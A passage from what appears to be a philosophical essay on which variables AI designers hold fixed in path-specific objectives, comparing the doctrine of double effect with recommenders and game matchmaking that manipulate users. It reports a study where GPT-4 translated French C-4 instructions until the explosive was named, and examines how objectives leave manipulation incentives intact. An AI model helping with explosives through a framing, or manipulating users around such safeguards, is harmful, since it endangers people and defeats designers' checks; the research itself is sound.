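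The two meanings of screening off can differ, but they are connected here. Holding an average fixed removes all the reward for changing individual opinions only if the individual opinions give no further information about the utility once the average is known. If clicks were 2*m*², holding *m* at 0 would be enough. The condition has to hold for whatever the recommender might do, not just in past data. If two users' opinions have always moved together, their past clicks will equal 2*m*² exactly, but this can change once a recommender learns to move their opinions separately.

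The relevant outcome for the designer is the utility, not the harm. Suppose that clicks depend only on the average opinion, but quarrels between users depend on how far apart their opinions are. Holding the average fixed then removes every incentive to change opinions, even though the average carries no information about quarrels. Any increase in quarrels is a side effect. Conversely, holding fixed a variable that describes the harm perfectly may remove no incentive, as with "drowned" in the barging example.

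More detail about the population does not always help, because even the full distribution of opinions can hide changes in individuals. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) modelled a large population in which each user repeatedly receives the same random recommendation. In the limiting case where users have no attachment to their original opinions, each ends up with the recommended opinion. If the recommendations have the same bell-shaped distribution as the original opinions, with variance σ², the distribution of opinions ends up unchanged. Surveys would show no change, although the average squared change in a user's opinion is 2σ².

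The system in this model earns more when a recommendation is close to the user's opinion, so it profits when each user's opinion moves toward what it keeps showing. It would still profit this way if a designer held fixed the entire distribution of opinions, which contains far more information than the average.

A site's records of one person can also be too coarse. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. If a designer held the record of clicks fixed instead of the interests behind it, a recommender could still gain by changing those interests.

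Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* argues against always using the finest variables available in causal research, since coarse variables are easier to measure and can reveal patterns that hold across many cases. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock 2023) notes, for example, that LDL is very difficult to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from total cholesterol and other readings. Dong does recommend replacing an aggregate with its parts when their effects differ too much. Holding one part fixed while still treating the aggregate as the cause is not a compromise, because the aggregate can then change only if the other part does. For the same reason, a designer who holds both the average and the first user's opinion fixed has in effect held the second user's opinion fixed too.

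### The same mistakes in the bombing cases

Holding "drowned" fixed fails for the same reason that the doctrine of double effect fails to rule out a terror bomber who needs his victims only to seem dead. In the fork graph of the raid, where the deaths lie on a side branch, an objective that held deaths at zero would still score the raid at 9. In both cases the variable is too narrow, because it covers the harm but leaves out the event that is useful to the agent and that causes or constitutes the harm.

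In the barging example, we solved the problem by holding fixed "in the river", which describes what the agent does to the person, instead of the resulting harm. Quinn and McMahan similarly ask what the bomber intends to do to people rather than whether he intends their deaths. If we hold "civilians struck by the blast" at "no", the terror raid is worth −1, since the enemy sees nothing to make it surrender. A tactical raid with the same cost and benefit is still worth 9, because the blast destroys the factory whether or not it strikes anyone. Even this variable is too narrow for Johnston's attackers, who need only an explosion that shows on a screen.

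Holding the person's whole position fixed corresponds to the loose reading of intention, which counts whatever is close to the means as intended. If a single variable covers both the damage to the target and the deaths nearby, holding it fixed removes both the terror bomber's and the tactical bomber's reason to fly, just as holding the position fixed removed the reward for asking the person to step aside. The comparison is imperfect because asking hurts nobody, so losing that option is plainly bad, whereas a tactical raid kills people, and a pacifist would not mind losing that option.

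The killer at the zoo is a closer counterpart to the average opinion. The magnate will pay for the death of the first mammal the killer sees, which could be a zebra or a zookeeper. In Spirtes and Scheines's terms, "the first mammal dies" is unambiguous for the payment, which is the same either way, but ambiguous for whether a human being dies. The coarse description is enough for the killer's plan, but it leaves out whether the victim is human, which matters most to everyone else.

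In training, a variable that is too broad is easier to notice than one that is too narrow. The agent earns 1 where it could have earned 8, and someone is likely to ask why. With a variable that is too narrow, the agent earns the full 10, so the reward doesn't reveal the mistake. A team that adjusts its variables until performance recovers may therefore end up making them too narrow.

A designer who already knows that barging is wrong and asking is fine may choose the variable that makes the agent ask, and nobody will object that the choice was made to fit the verdict. A moral philosopher who does the same with the bombers is open to Delaney's complaint about backsolving, because the doctrine of double effect was supposed to explain why one raid is worse than the other.

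## Variables that cannot be changed separately

In the barging example, we split a person's position into two variables, "in the river" and "on the bank", that could not both be true. This caused no problem because we never had to score a plan with the person in both places. But some tests of intention and some training objectives require a combination of values that never occurs, and then it is unclear what the result means.

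### When every combination is possible

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher Jim Woodward calls a set of variables *independently fixable* if separate interventions could set them to every combination of the values each can take by itself. He uses this condition to decide which variables are distinct enough for one to cause another.

"Possible" is meant broadly here, so that logic, mathematics and the meanings of words can rule out a combination but causal laws cannot. If causal laws could, the condition would fail whenever a cause was certain to produce its effect.

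Woodward uses an example from David Lewis to illustrate variables that cannot be changed separately. One variable records whether someone says "hello" loudly, and the other records whether they say it at all. Nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying it, so one of the four combinations of values is impossible.

The potholers' story has the same pattern. The man in the mouth of the cave could be whole and alive, whole and dead, or in pieces and dead, but not in pieces and alive. A constitutive tie between variables therefore violates independent fixability. So does a definitional tie. For example, if a patient's HDL and LDL are both low, their total cannot be medium.

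Variables connected only by causation can be fixed independently. The explosion at the munitions factory may be certain to kill the neighbours, but they could survive it without contradiction. The same holds for Johnston's attackers, since only laws of nature connect their explosions to the deaths below. If FitzPatrick is right that crushing a skull does not logically entail hurting its owner, it also holds for the craniotomy. Independent fixability therefore cannot be the missing criterion of closeness, at least for anyone who wants the traditional verdicts, because it treats the surgeon like the tactical bomber.

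Two variables can be changed separately even when one describes a whole and the other describes a part of it. Ion channels are part of a nerve cell's membrane, but Hodgkin and Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to set the voltage across the membrane independently of what the channels were doing. Likewise, the people in a bombed area may be part of what the bomb hits, but "area destroyed" and "people dead" can still be changed separately if someone could survive in the rubble.

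Whether a combination of values is possible also depends on what we allow to vary. In an example from McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, a left and a right track cannot both be occupied if there is only one train, but they could be if there might have been a second. McDonald prefers to judge a model relative to a stated set of background possibilities.

The killer at the zoo shows why this matters for double effect. "The first mammal dies" and "the zookeeper dies" can vary separately if the first mammal he met could have been a zebra, but not if we hold fixed that it was the zookeeper.

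### What each test of intention makes us imagine

We apply the guarantee test by supposing that the harm happens without the agent's action, and the removal test by supposing that the action happens without the harm. The second is harder to suppose when the means constitutes the harm.

Suppose that using the dynamite costs the potholers 1 and escaping is worth 10:

```
dynamite → man in pieces → clear exit → escape
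           man in pieces → man dead
```

To apply the guarantee test, we imagine that nobody lights the dynamite and that the man dies anyway, perhaps of heart failure. His body still blocks the exit, so refraining is worth 0 and the potholers do not intend his death. Foot would have disliked this verdict, but we can understand the situation that produces it.

The removal test requires us to imagine that the dynamite goes off and leaves the man in pieces but alive. No such situation is possible, but we can still calculate a value for it, because in this graph the exit depends only on whether he is in pieces. The explosion is worth 9, so by this test the potholers again do not intend his death.

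We could consider only possible situations in which he survives, where his body must be whole. If he is still stuck, the explosion is worth −1 and the potholers do intend his death. If the blast has thrown him clear, the explosion is worth 9 and they don't intend it. The supposition that he survived does not specify which of these situations to imagine.

A training objective that holds the man's death fixed at "no" while the dynamite goes off relies on the same impossible combination. In this graph, that objective would not lower the explosion's score.

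The guarantee test can run into the same trouble. In the fork graph of Bennett's terror raid, it required us to imagine civilians who were dead but whose bodies were in working order. The removal test requires us to imagine civilians whose bodies are inoperative until the surrender and who then come back to life. That never happens, but it is not a contradiction, so the removal test's supposition is easier to make sense of here.

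| What the plan needs | Guarantee test: harm without the means | Removal test: means without the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A body in pieces | Dead but whole: possible | In pieces but alive: impossible |
| Bodies inoperative until the war ends | Dead but in working order: impossible | Inoperative, then alive again: possible only by a miracle |

The rows differ because being in pieces is one way of being dead, whereas being inoperative for a while is part of being dead. A person can therefore be dead without being in pieces, but not without being inoperative for a while.

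### Letting the tied variable change too

An obvious response is to stop holding one variable fixed when the other cannot change without it. Woodward defends a rule of this kind for causal questions. A gas's temperature *supervenes* on the motion of its molecules, meaning it cannot change unless the motion does. Proponents of "exclusion" arguments infer from this kind of dependence that features like temperature have no effects of their own. Woodward (2011) replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that these arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) adds that an intervention on the upper-level variable, such as temperature, simultaneously changes the lower-level one, such as molecular motion, in a consistent way.

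We can apply the same rule to intention. If guaranteeing the civilians' deaths also makes their bodies inoperative, the enemy sees what it would have seen after a raid, even if the bomber refrains. Refraining is then worth 10 and bombing 9, so Bennett's bomber intends the deaths. The tactical bomber still does not intend the neighbours' deaths, because guaranteeing them does nothing to the factory.

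The rule also changes the verdict on Bennett's politician, even though it may seem to give defenders of double effect the result they want. If the union were certain to break up for good, it would be out of action for the month he cares about, and he would not need to act. The rule therefore implies that he intends the permanent breakup, although he has no use for it. It also implies that someone who greets a friend loudly out of habit intends the loudness. The rule counts any outcome that includes the means as intended, even if the rest of the outcome has nothing to do with why the agent acted.

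Woodward's rule does not help with the potholers either. The man could be dead but still in one piece, and his body would still block the exit. Woodward proposed the rule for deciding what causes what, so it would need a separate defence as an account of intention.

### The sword and the mace

Some combinations are possible but never appear in the data an agent learns from. Armstrong and Gorman base an example on a real commercial practice, for which they cite a patent. A mobile game matches a new player against a stronger one who has an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the item made the difference, and buys it.

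An algorithm chooses a player's opponent to maximise what the player spends. Call the player's ranking of the items R₀ before the match and R after it. The designer wants to remove the incentive to manipulate the ranking, so the algorithm has to predict what the player would buy if the ranking were still R₀ and everything else were equal.

Armstrong and Gorman point out that "everything else" must be specified. A partial derivative is meaningful only if we know which other variables stay constant, and the same is true of an instruction to replace R with R₀. They therefore add a variable K for what the player learns about how to play. In their graph, the match affects purchases only through R and K.

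In the first version, the player can buy a useless wooden spoon, a longsword or the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom. The two swords are equally good, and the player knows this at the start, but the second is much flashier and costs more, say $20 instead of $5. The algorithm can choose between two equally skilled opponents, one with each sword.

Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, so K is the same. After facing the longsword, the player still ranks the swords equally and buys the cheaper one for $5. After facing the flashy sword, the player overrates it and buys it for $20. An ordinary algorithm therefore chooses the opponent with the flashy sword. An algorithm that holds the ranking at R₀ predicts a $5 purchase after either match, so it gains nothing by manipulating the player.

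The method works here because every match against a longsword produces a player who has learned about swords and still ranks them equally, which gives the algorithm data on what such players buy.

In the second version, a Flaming Poisoning Raging *Mace* of Doom replaces the flashy sword. The mace is as good as the longsword, but players use it differently. Someone who loses to the mace begins to learn how to fight with a mace and starts to overrate it, while someone who loses to the longsword learns about swords and keeps the original ranking. R and K now always change together.

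To score the mace match, the algorithm has to predict what a player would buy who had learned about maces but still ranked the two weapons equally. No such player has ever appeared. At least two models fit all the purchases that the algorithm has seen:

- **Ranking model:** players buy the mace if they rank it higher, and otherwise buy the longsword.
- **Knowledge model:** players buy whichever weapon they have learned about.

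| Match | Ranking | Knowledge | Seen in the data? | Ranking model | Knowledge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Equal | Swords | Yes | $5 | $5 |
| Mace | Mace higher | Maces | Yes | $20 | $20 |
| Mace, with ranking held | Equal | Maces | No | $5 | $20 |

Holding R fixed works as the designer intended if the algorithm has learned the ranking model. If it has learned the knowledge model, K takes the place of R, so holding R fixed changes nothing. The mace match still scores $20, so the algorithm still matches new players with mace-wielders.

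Armstrong and Gorman argue that this will be common. An algorithm with no information about rankings will detect that whatever players learn in manipulative matches is associated with high spending. Giving the algorithm the rankings and holding them at R₀ may weaken that association, but there is no general reason to expect it to disappear.

More data might include a few players who learn about maces without changing their ranking, but these players may be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it is beautiful. The algorithm would then choose everyone's opponents according to what this artist does. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that the algorithm's behaviour could become unpredictable.

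No experiment could produce the man in the cave who is in pieces and alive, but a game company could produce the missing player by giving some players a tutorial that teaches them to use the mace and shows them that it is no better than the longsword. If they then buy the longsword, the knowledge model is wrong. This will be harder to do if the measures of R and K partly record the same judgments about swords and maces, as Armstrong and Gorman suspect, because no tutorial could then change one measure without changing the other at all.

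Armstrong had earlier proposed avoiding the problem by holding a random future event fixed. Nothing the agent does now can be correlated with such an event, so no other variable can stand in for it. But most of the things designers want to protect, such as a player's opinion of a mace, are not random events.

### Redrawing the game

In the mace case, Everitt and his co-authors can be right that any remaining influence on the ranking is a side effect, and Armstrong and Gorman can still be right that the algorithm acts as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. The algorithm has a control incentive over knowledge, because the path from the match through knowledge to purchases remains, but it has none over the ranking. Under the knowledge model, it changes what players know because this increases purchases, and their ranking changes with it every time. The theorem about incentives is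 correct, but the players end up with the same false belief about the mace. Farquhar and colleagues suggest calling such results "incentivized side-effects" and leave them as an important problem for future work.

One commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post suggested that the counterexample would fail if an arrow also led directly from the match to purchases, since the designer could then hold R and K fixed together. Koen Holtman, who works on similar agent designs, objected to reading so much into the number of variables on a path. We can replace a path through a variable with a single arrow, or do the reverse, and the model will make equivalent predictions. On this view, the number of variables reflects the chosen level of abstraction rather than a fact about the world.

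Holtman also redrew the game's graph with a direct arrow from the match to purchases, because the match clearly affects spending through more than rankings and knowledge. An opponent who steals all the player's possessions, for example, also increases spending, since the player has to replace them. Holtman then added knowledge as a separate variable, with an arrow linking it to the ranking, and held both fixed. This partly solves the problem of unlikely worlds, because the algorithm no longer has to model a player whose knowledge has changed but whose ranking hasn't.

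A designer could keep taking channels out of the direct arrow and holding each one fixed, but the algorithm would become steadily worse at increasing purchases. Holtman remarks that choosing opponents at random would be an easier way to get that result.

As Holtman points out, the two graphs can predict the same purchases. They can still lead to different objectives, because a designer can hold knowledge fixed only in a graph that includes it. Armstrong and Gorman's success in the sword case depended on leaving out the direct arrow. Adding it also brings back the original difficulty. If something else about a match may affect spending, the data cannot show whether players buy the flashy sword because they overrate it or because of some other feature of the matches in which they come across it.

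### Scores that no experiment can reveal

The tutorial would settle the mace case because it creates the missing kind of player. In other cases, a designer could not learn the score even by running every possible experiment. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when this happens.

Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. It can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. In their graph, every variable except the headaches affects survival directly:

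```
AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
      pneumonia → survival
AZT → headaches → painkillers → survival
AZT → survival
```

Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took painkillers as they would have done without AZT. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so we can set the headaches to what they would have been without AZT. One experiment measures how common each level of headache is without AZT. Another sets the headaches of patients on AZT to each level and measures survival. Averaging the survival results, weighted by how common each headache level is without AZT, gives the answer.

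The same question about antibiotics has no such answer, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. For the direct path, we need the pneumonia status that the patient would have with AZT, but for the path through antibiotics, we need the status that the same patient would have without it. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*.

In general, a variable W is a recanting witness if three paths exist:

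1. a path from the action to W that we count;
2. a path from W to the outcome that we count;
3. a path from W to the outcome that we ignore.

Avin and colleagues proved that experiments cannot determine the effect if there is such a variable, but can if there is none, provided that no background factor influences more than one variable. In the simple recommender example, posts change opinions directly and there is no witness, so experiments are enough.

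They proved the negative result by constructing two models that agree about every experiment and disagree about the effect. We can adapt their construction to a recommender whose political posts make some users angry. Angry users become polarised and calm users do not. A user clicks nine times if both angry and polarised, and political posts get one extra click from everybody:

```
posts → anger → opinion → clicks
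        anger → clicks
posts → clicks
```

There are three equally common types of user. The two models differ only in how the types react, with the first mood in each cell for apolitical posts and the second for political ones:

| User | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First type | Angry / calm | Calm / calm |
| Second type | Calm / angry | Calm / angry |
| Third type | Calm / angry | Angry / angry |

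In both models, a third of users are angry after apolitical posts and two thirds after political posts. Apolitical posts average 3 clicks and political posts average 7. Intervening on anger or opinion also gives the same results in both models, because everything after anger works the same way.

We now hold opinion at the value it would have had with apolitical posts. To score political posts, we need to know how many users would be polarised after apolitical posts *and* angry after political ones. In model A there are none, so political posts score only the extra 1. In model B the third type qualifies, so they score 3 + 1 = 4. Apolitical posts score 3 in both models. The recommender should therefore choose apolitical posts if model A is true and political posts if model B is true. No experiment can show which model is true, so experiments can only establish that political posts score between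 1 and 4.

The obstacle is the nested counterfactual, because no real episode contains one user's reactions to both kinds of post. This doesn't matter in a linear model. If anger and polarisation each added a fixed number of clicks, we would need only the proportion of users who were angry and the proportion who were polarised, and we can measure both in experiments.

Path-specific objectives usually face this obstacle once they cover more than one time step. The objective includes the direct effect of the robust part of the state on later rewards but excludes its effect on the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a designer can still calculate the score in a simulation by rerunning the same user with the same random draws. Outside a simulation, the designer has to make further assumptions about how a person's reactions in the two situations are related,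 or settle for upper and lower bounds.

Later statisticians have tried to do without such comparisons. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of causal paths that avoids nested counterfactuals and is limited to claims that a future randomised trial could test. It also proves that this approach and the older one remain closely linked under the usual structural models, unless there is a recanting witness. A designer whose recommender makes users angry therefore could not expect to recover the missing score just by adopting the newer theory.

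## Criteria for choosing the variables, and whose model supplies them

When a score is impossible or unmeasurable, a designer may be able to avoid it by describing the situation with different variables. Philosophers and statisticians have published criteria for choosing variables, but they wrote them for causal research, not for ethics or training agents.

### Variables that suit causal research

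Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis and asks what makes them better. His criteria include these:

- We should be able to set the variables to any combination of values, which is independent fixability.
- Changing a variable should have the same effects however we change it.
- The variables should give a sparse graph, with few arrows.
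- The relationships between them should stay stable when circumstances change.
- People should be able to measure and manipulate them in practice.

Total cholesterol and the average opinion of a site's users both fail the requirement about effects. The practical requirement counts against using a user's "true" preferences as a variable, because nobody knows how to measure them.

In the cave case, independent fixability rules out separate variables for "in pieces" and "dead". If we drop "in pieces", the stuck man's death clears the exit in the resulting graph, which wrongly predicts that heart failure would free the potholers. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) uses false or misleading predictions of this kind to motivate its guidelines for choosing variables. If we drop "dead" instead, the predictions about the exit are correct, but the death disappears from the model. *Defaults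 and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) points out that oxygen cannot be a cause of a forest fire in a model that has no variable for oxygen. By the same reasoning, nobody can intend the man's death in a model that has no variable for it.

A better choice is a single variable for the man's condition, with the values "alive", "dead but whole" and "in pieces". These values exclude each other and cover every possibility, which McDonald says everyone agrees a variable's values should do. If we guarantee "in pieces", the potholers no longer need the dynamite, so they intend him to be in pieces. He is dead under two of the three values, and we can't tell from the model whether intending one of those two counts as intending his death, which was Foot's original question.

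The criteria favour separate variables for things that can vary separately. Woodward thinks a set of variables is sometimes defective if it cannot express how manipulating one thing would change another. A single variable for "crushed skull and dead child" has this defect, since it cannot represent a child who dies with its skull intact, in which case the mother would not be saved. But with two variables, the surgeon does not intend the death. Anyone who merges them to get the traditional verdict on craniotomy is overruling the causal criteria for moral reasons.

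McDonald also describes a disputed condition, that a model should represent only *serious* possibilities. Without it, the Queen's failure to water your plants counts as a cause of their death, because they would have lived if she had watered them. This condition leaves the most room for moral judgment, because someone has to decide what is serious. It is also risky for a designer, who may leave out a ditch full of thorns beside the path because it seems too far-fetched. An agent that searches widely for high rewards may still find a use for the ditch.

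### More than one acceptable list

Several lists of variables may meet the criteria equally well. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can be equivalent descriptions of the same causal system. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends the result and takes it to suggest that no set is the correct one.

This matters more to a designer than to a scientist. The two users' opinions, *x* and *y*, predict clicks exactly as well as their average, *m*, together with half the difference between them. But holding one member of a pair fixed gives a different objective for each pair. Suppose again that clicks equal *x*² + *y*² and both users start at 0:

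| Where the recommender moves the users | Actual clicks | Score with *x* held at 0 | Score with *m* held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| To 1 and −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's approach constrains the choice of variables too little to settle even how detailed an explanation should be. If a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour, we can explain the crash with a variable whose values are 50 and 20 miles per hour, or with one whose values are "over 30" and "not over 30". The approach gives no reason to prefer either. Franklin-Hall considers requiring a variable to cover every possible state of the cause, but finds that this favours explanations so general that they are almost uninformative. A designer who followed that requirement might end up with a variable for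 "everything that affects the reward", and holding it fixed would give every action the same score.

*Causes and Explanations* calls the choice of model ultimately subjective and says that it depends partly on what the model is for. Woodward agrees that goals matter but denies that this makes the choice arbitrary. Once the goal is causal explanation, facts about the system determine which variables serve it. Similarly, in training, once a designer has decided which kinds of influence the agent should not benefit from, facts could determine which variables screen them off. Woodward's criteria do not help with the designer's decision, because he did not design them to track moral importance.

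### Interventions with a definite meaning

Dong examines a narrower requirement, that interventions on a variable be *well defined*. For Dong, an intervention is well defined if the effect we want to know about is definite and the intervention is a suitable way to find it. Other versions of the requirement are stricter.

The statistician Paul Holland counted only *treatments* as causes, meaning things an experimenter could in principle assign to people, such as drugs or diets. This excludes attributes, such as obesity. A designer who followed Holland could treat a recommender's posts as a cause of clicks, but could not hold a user's opinion fixed, because an opinion is an attribute. Dong considers this too restrictive, since scientists routinely treat attributes like mass as causes.

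The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman required that different ways of setting a variable have the same result. They concluded that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined because it depends on whether people lose weight through diet or exercise. Judea Pearl rejects this conclusion in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* and defines the effect by a hypothetical minimal intervention, which changes nothing beyond what changing obesity requires. A path-specific objective relies on a similar idea when it replaces a user's opinion without specifying how anyone would change it.

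Dong largely agrees with Pearl but thinks he underestimates some difficulties. One arises when people disagree about what a variable consists of. Depending on whether race is biological, social or both, "changing someone's race" could mean changing quite different things. A designer who wanted to hold "radicalised" fixed would have a similar problem. If the word covers only a user's beliefs, the recommender can still gain by making him readier to use violence.

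Direct effects can also be hard to find. Dong supposes that a person's sex has a definite overall effect on their choice of college subject. Even then, we might be unable to find its *direct* effect, with sex biases held fixed, because all our data come from a society in which those biases are always present. Path-specific objectives require this kind of effect. For example, if everyone on a site has spent years reading recommended posts, the site may have no data on what people would click on if those posts hadn't influenced their opinions.

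Casini and colleagues try to detect ill-defined variables from data. In their main example, HDL causes one disease and LDL causes another, but researchers record only total cholesterol and the two diseases. Each disease is correlated with total cholesterol, and the diseases are not correlated with each other. Among people with the same total, however, the diseases are correlated, because anyone with more HDL must have less LDL. Given this pattern, a standard search algorithm gets the causal direction backwards and returns both diseases as causes of high cholesterol.

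To avoid this mistake, Casini and colleagues break the data into *shocks*, the independent random influences on each variable. If the diseases caused high cholesterol, we would expect cholesterol to have a shock of its own, from something that affected cholesterol but neither disease. It has none, because every shock to total cholesterol comes through HDL or LDL and so also affects a disease. They prove that, given their assumptions, a variable with this pattern is ill defined and has two underlying components.

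This method could catch the average opinion of two users if the site also recorded something each user's opinion affects, such as political donations. The two opinions must also vary independently, because if they had always moved together in the past, the donations would be correlated and the proof would not apply.

These criteria would not have helped the designer of the barging agent foresee the problem. "Drowned" is easy to measure, has a clear meaning, and has a definite effect on the reward, namely zero. The variable that made the agent ask politely meets the criteria less well, because a person who is "not in the river" may be on the path or on the bank, and the reward depends on which.

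### Three rules for what to hold fixed

The rules below extrapolate from the views of philosophers who wrote about closeness but were not designing training objectives. The scores are invented. On the strict view, the designer would hold only the harm fixed. FitzPatrick's constitutive view suggests also holding fixed whatever constitutes the harm. Quinn's view suggests holding fixed every variable through which a person's involvement serves the agent's goal.

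The table applies these rules to the barging agent and to bombing raids that do 1 unit of harm and 10 units of good. In the terror raid, the enemy reacts only to the sight of wrecked bodies.

| Plan | Plain reward | Harm held fixed | Harm and what makes it up | Useful involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask politely | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
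| Terror raid | 9 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Tactical raid, civilians next door | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tactical raid, cleaner inside the factory | 9 | 9 | −1 | 9 |

The strict rule changes none of these scores. It leaves all of the agent's harmless options open, but it protects people only when the harm itself leads to the reward.

The constitutive rule stops the terror raid if FitzPatrick is right that being hit by ordinary lethal bombs constitutes being killed. It does not stop the barging, because falling into the river only causes the drowning. Something like water in the lungs constitutes it, and the agent gains nothing from that. If the designer counted being knocked into a river as a harm in its own right, barging would score 0 and asking 8. That would be the ideal result, but it depends on choosing a harm that happens to lie on the agent's path.

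The rule's result for the tactical raid depends on where the victims are. If destroying the factory constitutes the death of a cleaner inside it, the designer has to hold "factory destroyed" fixed. The pilot then gains nothing even from a harmless raid at night, when the factory is empty. To restore that gain, the designer would have to make the rule depend on whether anyone is inside.

The rule based on Quinn prevents both the barging and the terror raid, and permits both tactical raids. But it also removes the agent's option of asking, which lowers its best score from 8 to 1. A recommender system would lose far more. Its users serve its goal by clicking, so the designer would have to hold the clicks fixed, and the recommender would have nothing left to improve.

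Quinn would not object to asking someone to step aside, since it harms nobody and the person moves voluntarily. We could therefore hold fixed only the harmful kinds of involvement, as we do when we count "river" as "path", but then the designer has to foresee harms such as landing in a ditch. We could instead hold "moved against their will" at "no". Barging would then score 0 wherever the person landed, even in a ditch nobody had foreseen, and asking would still score 8.

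An agent with this objective would still gain by shouting that the path was collapsing, because the person would then move willingly. The designer could count a move as unwilling if it depends on a false belief that the agent caused, but would then need a way to measure what people believe and why they act.

None of the three rules affects Delaney's infrared pilot, who finds a plutonium store by aiming at the people near it. He uses their position but does not need to change it. Holding "struck by the blast" at "no" for these people would not affect him either, since the store would still be destroyed.

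### Louis and the translated instructions

All three rules assume that the agent and the designer divide the world into the same variables. But Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, runs over a pedestrian without knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle, so he thinks there are two people where an informed observer sees one. Ward and colleagues judge his intentions by his own model.

Louis's model is the right one for deciding what he intended, but his uncle needs protection whatever Louis believes. Suppose an automated car in Louis's place saves time by driving through a pedestrian, and its designer has held "uncle struck" fixed. If the car calculates the score from a model like Louis's, hitting the pedestrian still counts as saving time, because in that model hitting the pedestrian doesn't affect whether the uncle is struck. That gain disappears if the designer calculates the score from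 an accurate model.

It can be hard to tell which model an agent has. Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

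In another conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, and it did. When the researchers repeated the request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to know already how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the outcome was guaranteed, so a naive use of the test implies that it had originally intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

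Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4, like Louis, may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have had the right model all along, and the name may have shifted its priorities from helpfulness to harmlessness, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

The extra sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the subject. Two more prompts could separate these effects. One would name C-4 without claiming to know how to make it, and the other would say "I already know how to do this" without naming C-4. If GPT-4 refused the first and answered the second, the name would explain the change, and the original result would not be evidence of intention. We still would not know which reading was correct, because the name could matter on either one. A designer who tells a language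 model to ignore its effect on "whether the user can make C-4" has the same problem, since the instruction may change how the model represents the task.

### Goals at different levels of detail

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that we can measure an agent's goals objectively. One of their reasons closely resembles the closeness problem. They ask how we could distinguish a goal with several conditions from one with the same conditions plus another. For example, a tennis player may aim to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin or within a certain time. In the closeness problem, "dead" likewise adds a condition to "seeming dead until the war is over".

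They also imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. The guarantee test can separate these two goals with the right experiment. If the mouse keeps searching after we give it white cheese, it was not after cheese as such. If it stops after we give it yellow plastic, yellowness was enough. But if all the cheese in its world is yellow and nothing else is, we can't tell from the mouse's choices which it wants.

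Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits the system it describes. They accept that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully. On this view, experiments can still rule out some interpretations, as the white cheese experiment does.

Their experiment on looking inside a system is less persuasive. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, but these networks were very simple, and other researchers look for goals in a model's internal activity instead of its weights.

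### Same behaviour, different choice

Even if an observer and an agent use the same variables, the agent's behaviour may not reveal what it would do if one of them were held fixed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned how each treatment affects patients' blood pressure and their chance of a good outcome. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level.

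Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that the AI might have learned. The models agree about how often every combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs with each treatment, so they lead to the same choices for ordinary patients. The figures are the chances of a good outcome:

| Treatment | Ordinary patients, both models | Blood pressure fixed, first model | Blood pressure fixed, second model |
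|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With blood pressure fixed, the AI will choose treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second. No amount of watching it treat ordinary patients can show which it will choose.

Watching the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities, particularly if some of those environments include experiments on the variable in question. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any of its options.

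They prove similar limits on what we can learn about an AI's view of its own effects. Suppose the AI counts a decision as fair if the person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Its behaviour can never show that it believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair. Behaviour reveals more about harm, but often not much. For ordinary patients, the AI's behaviour is consistent with believing that treatment 1 harms nobody, and also with believing that it harms as many as 40 per cent, who would have done well on treatment 0.

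### When the agent has no such variable

If the barging agent's designer counts "river" as "path", but the agent's own model includes only whether the path is clear, the result depends on who calculates the score.

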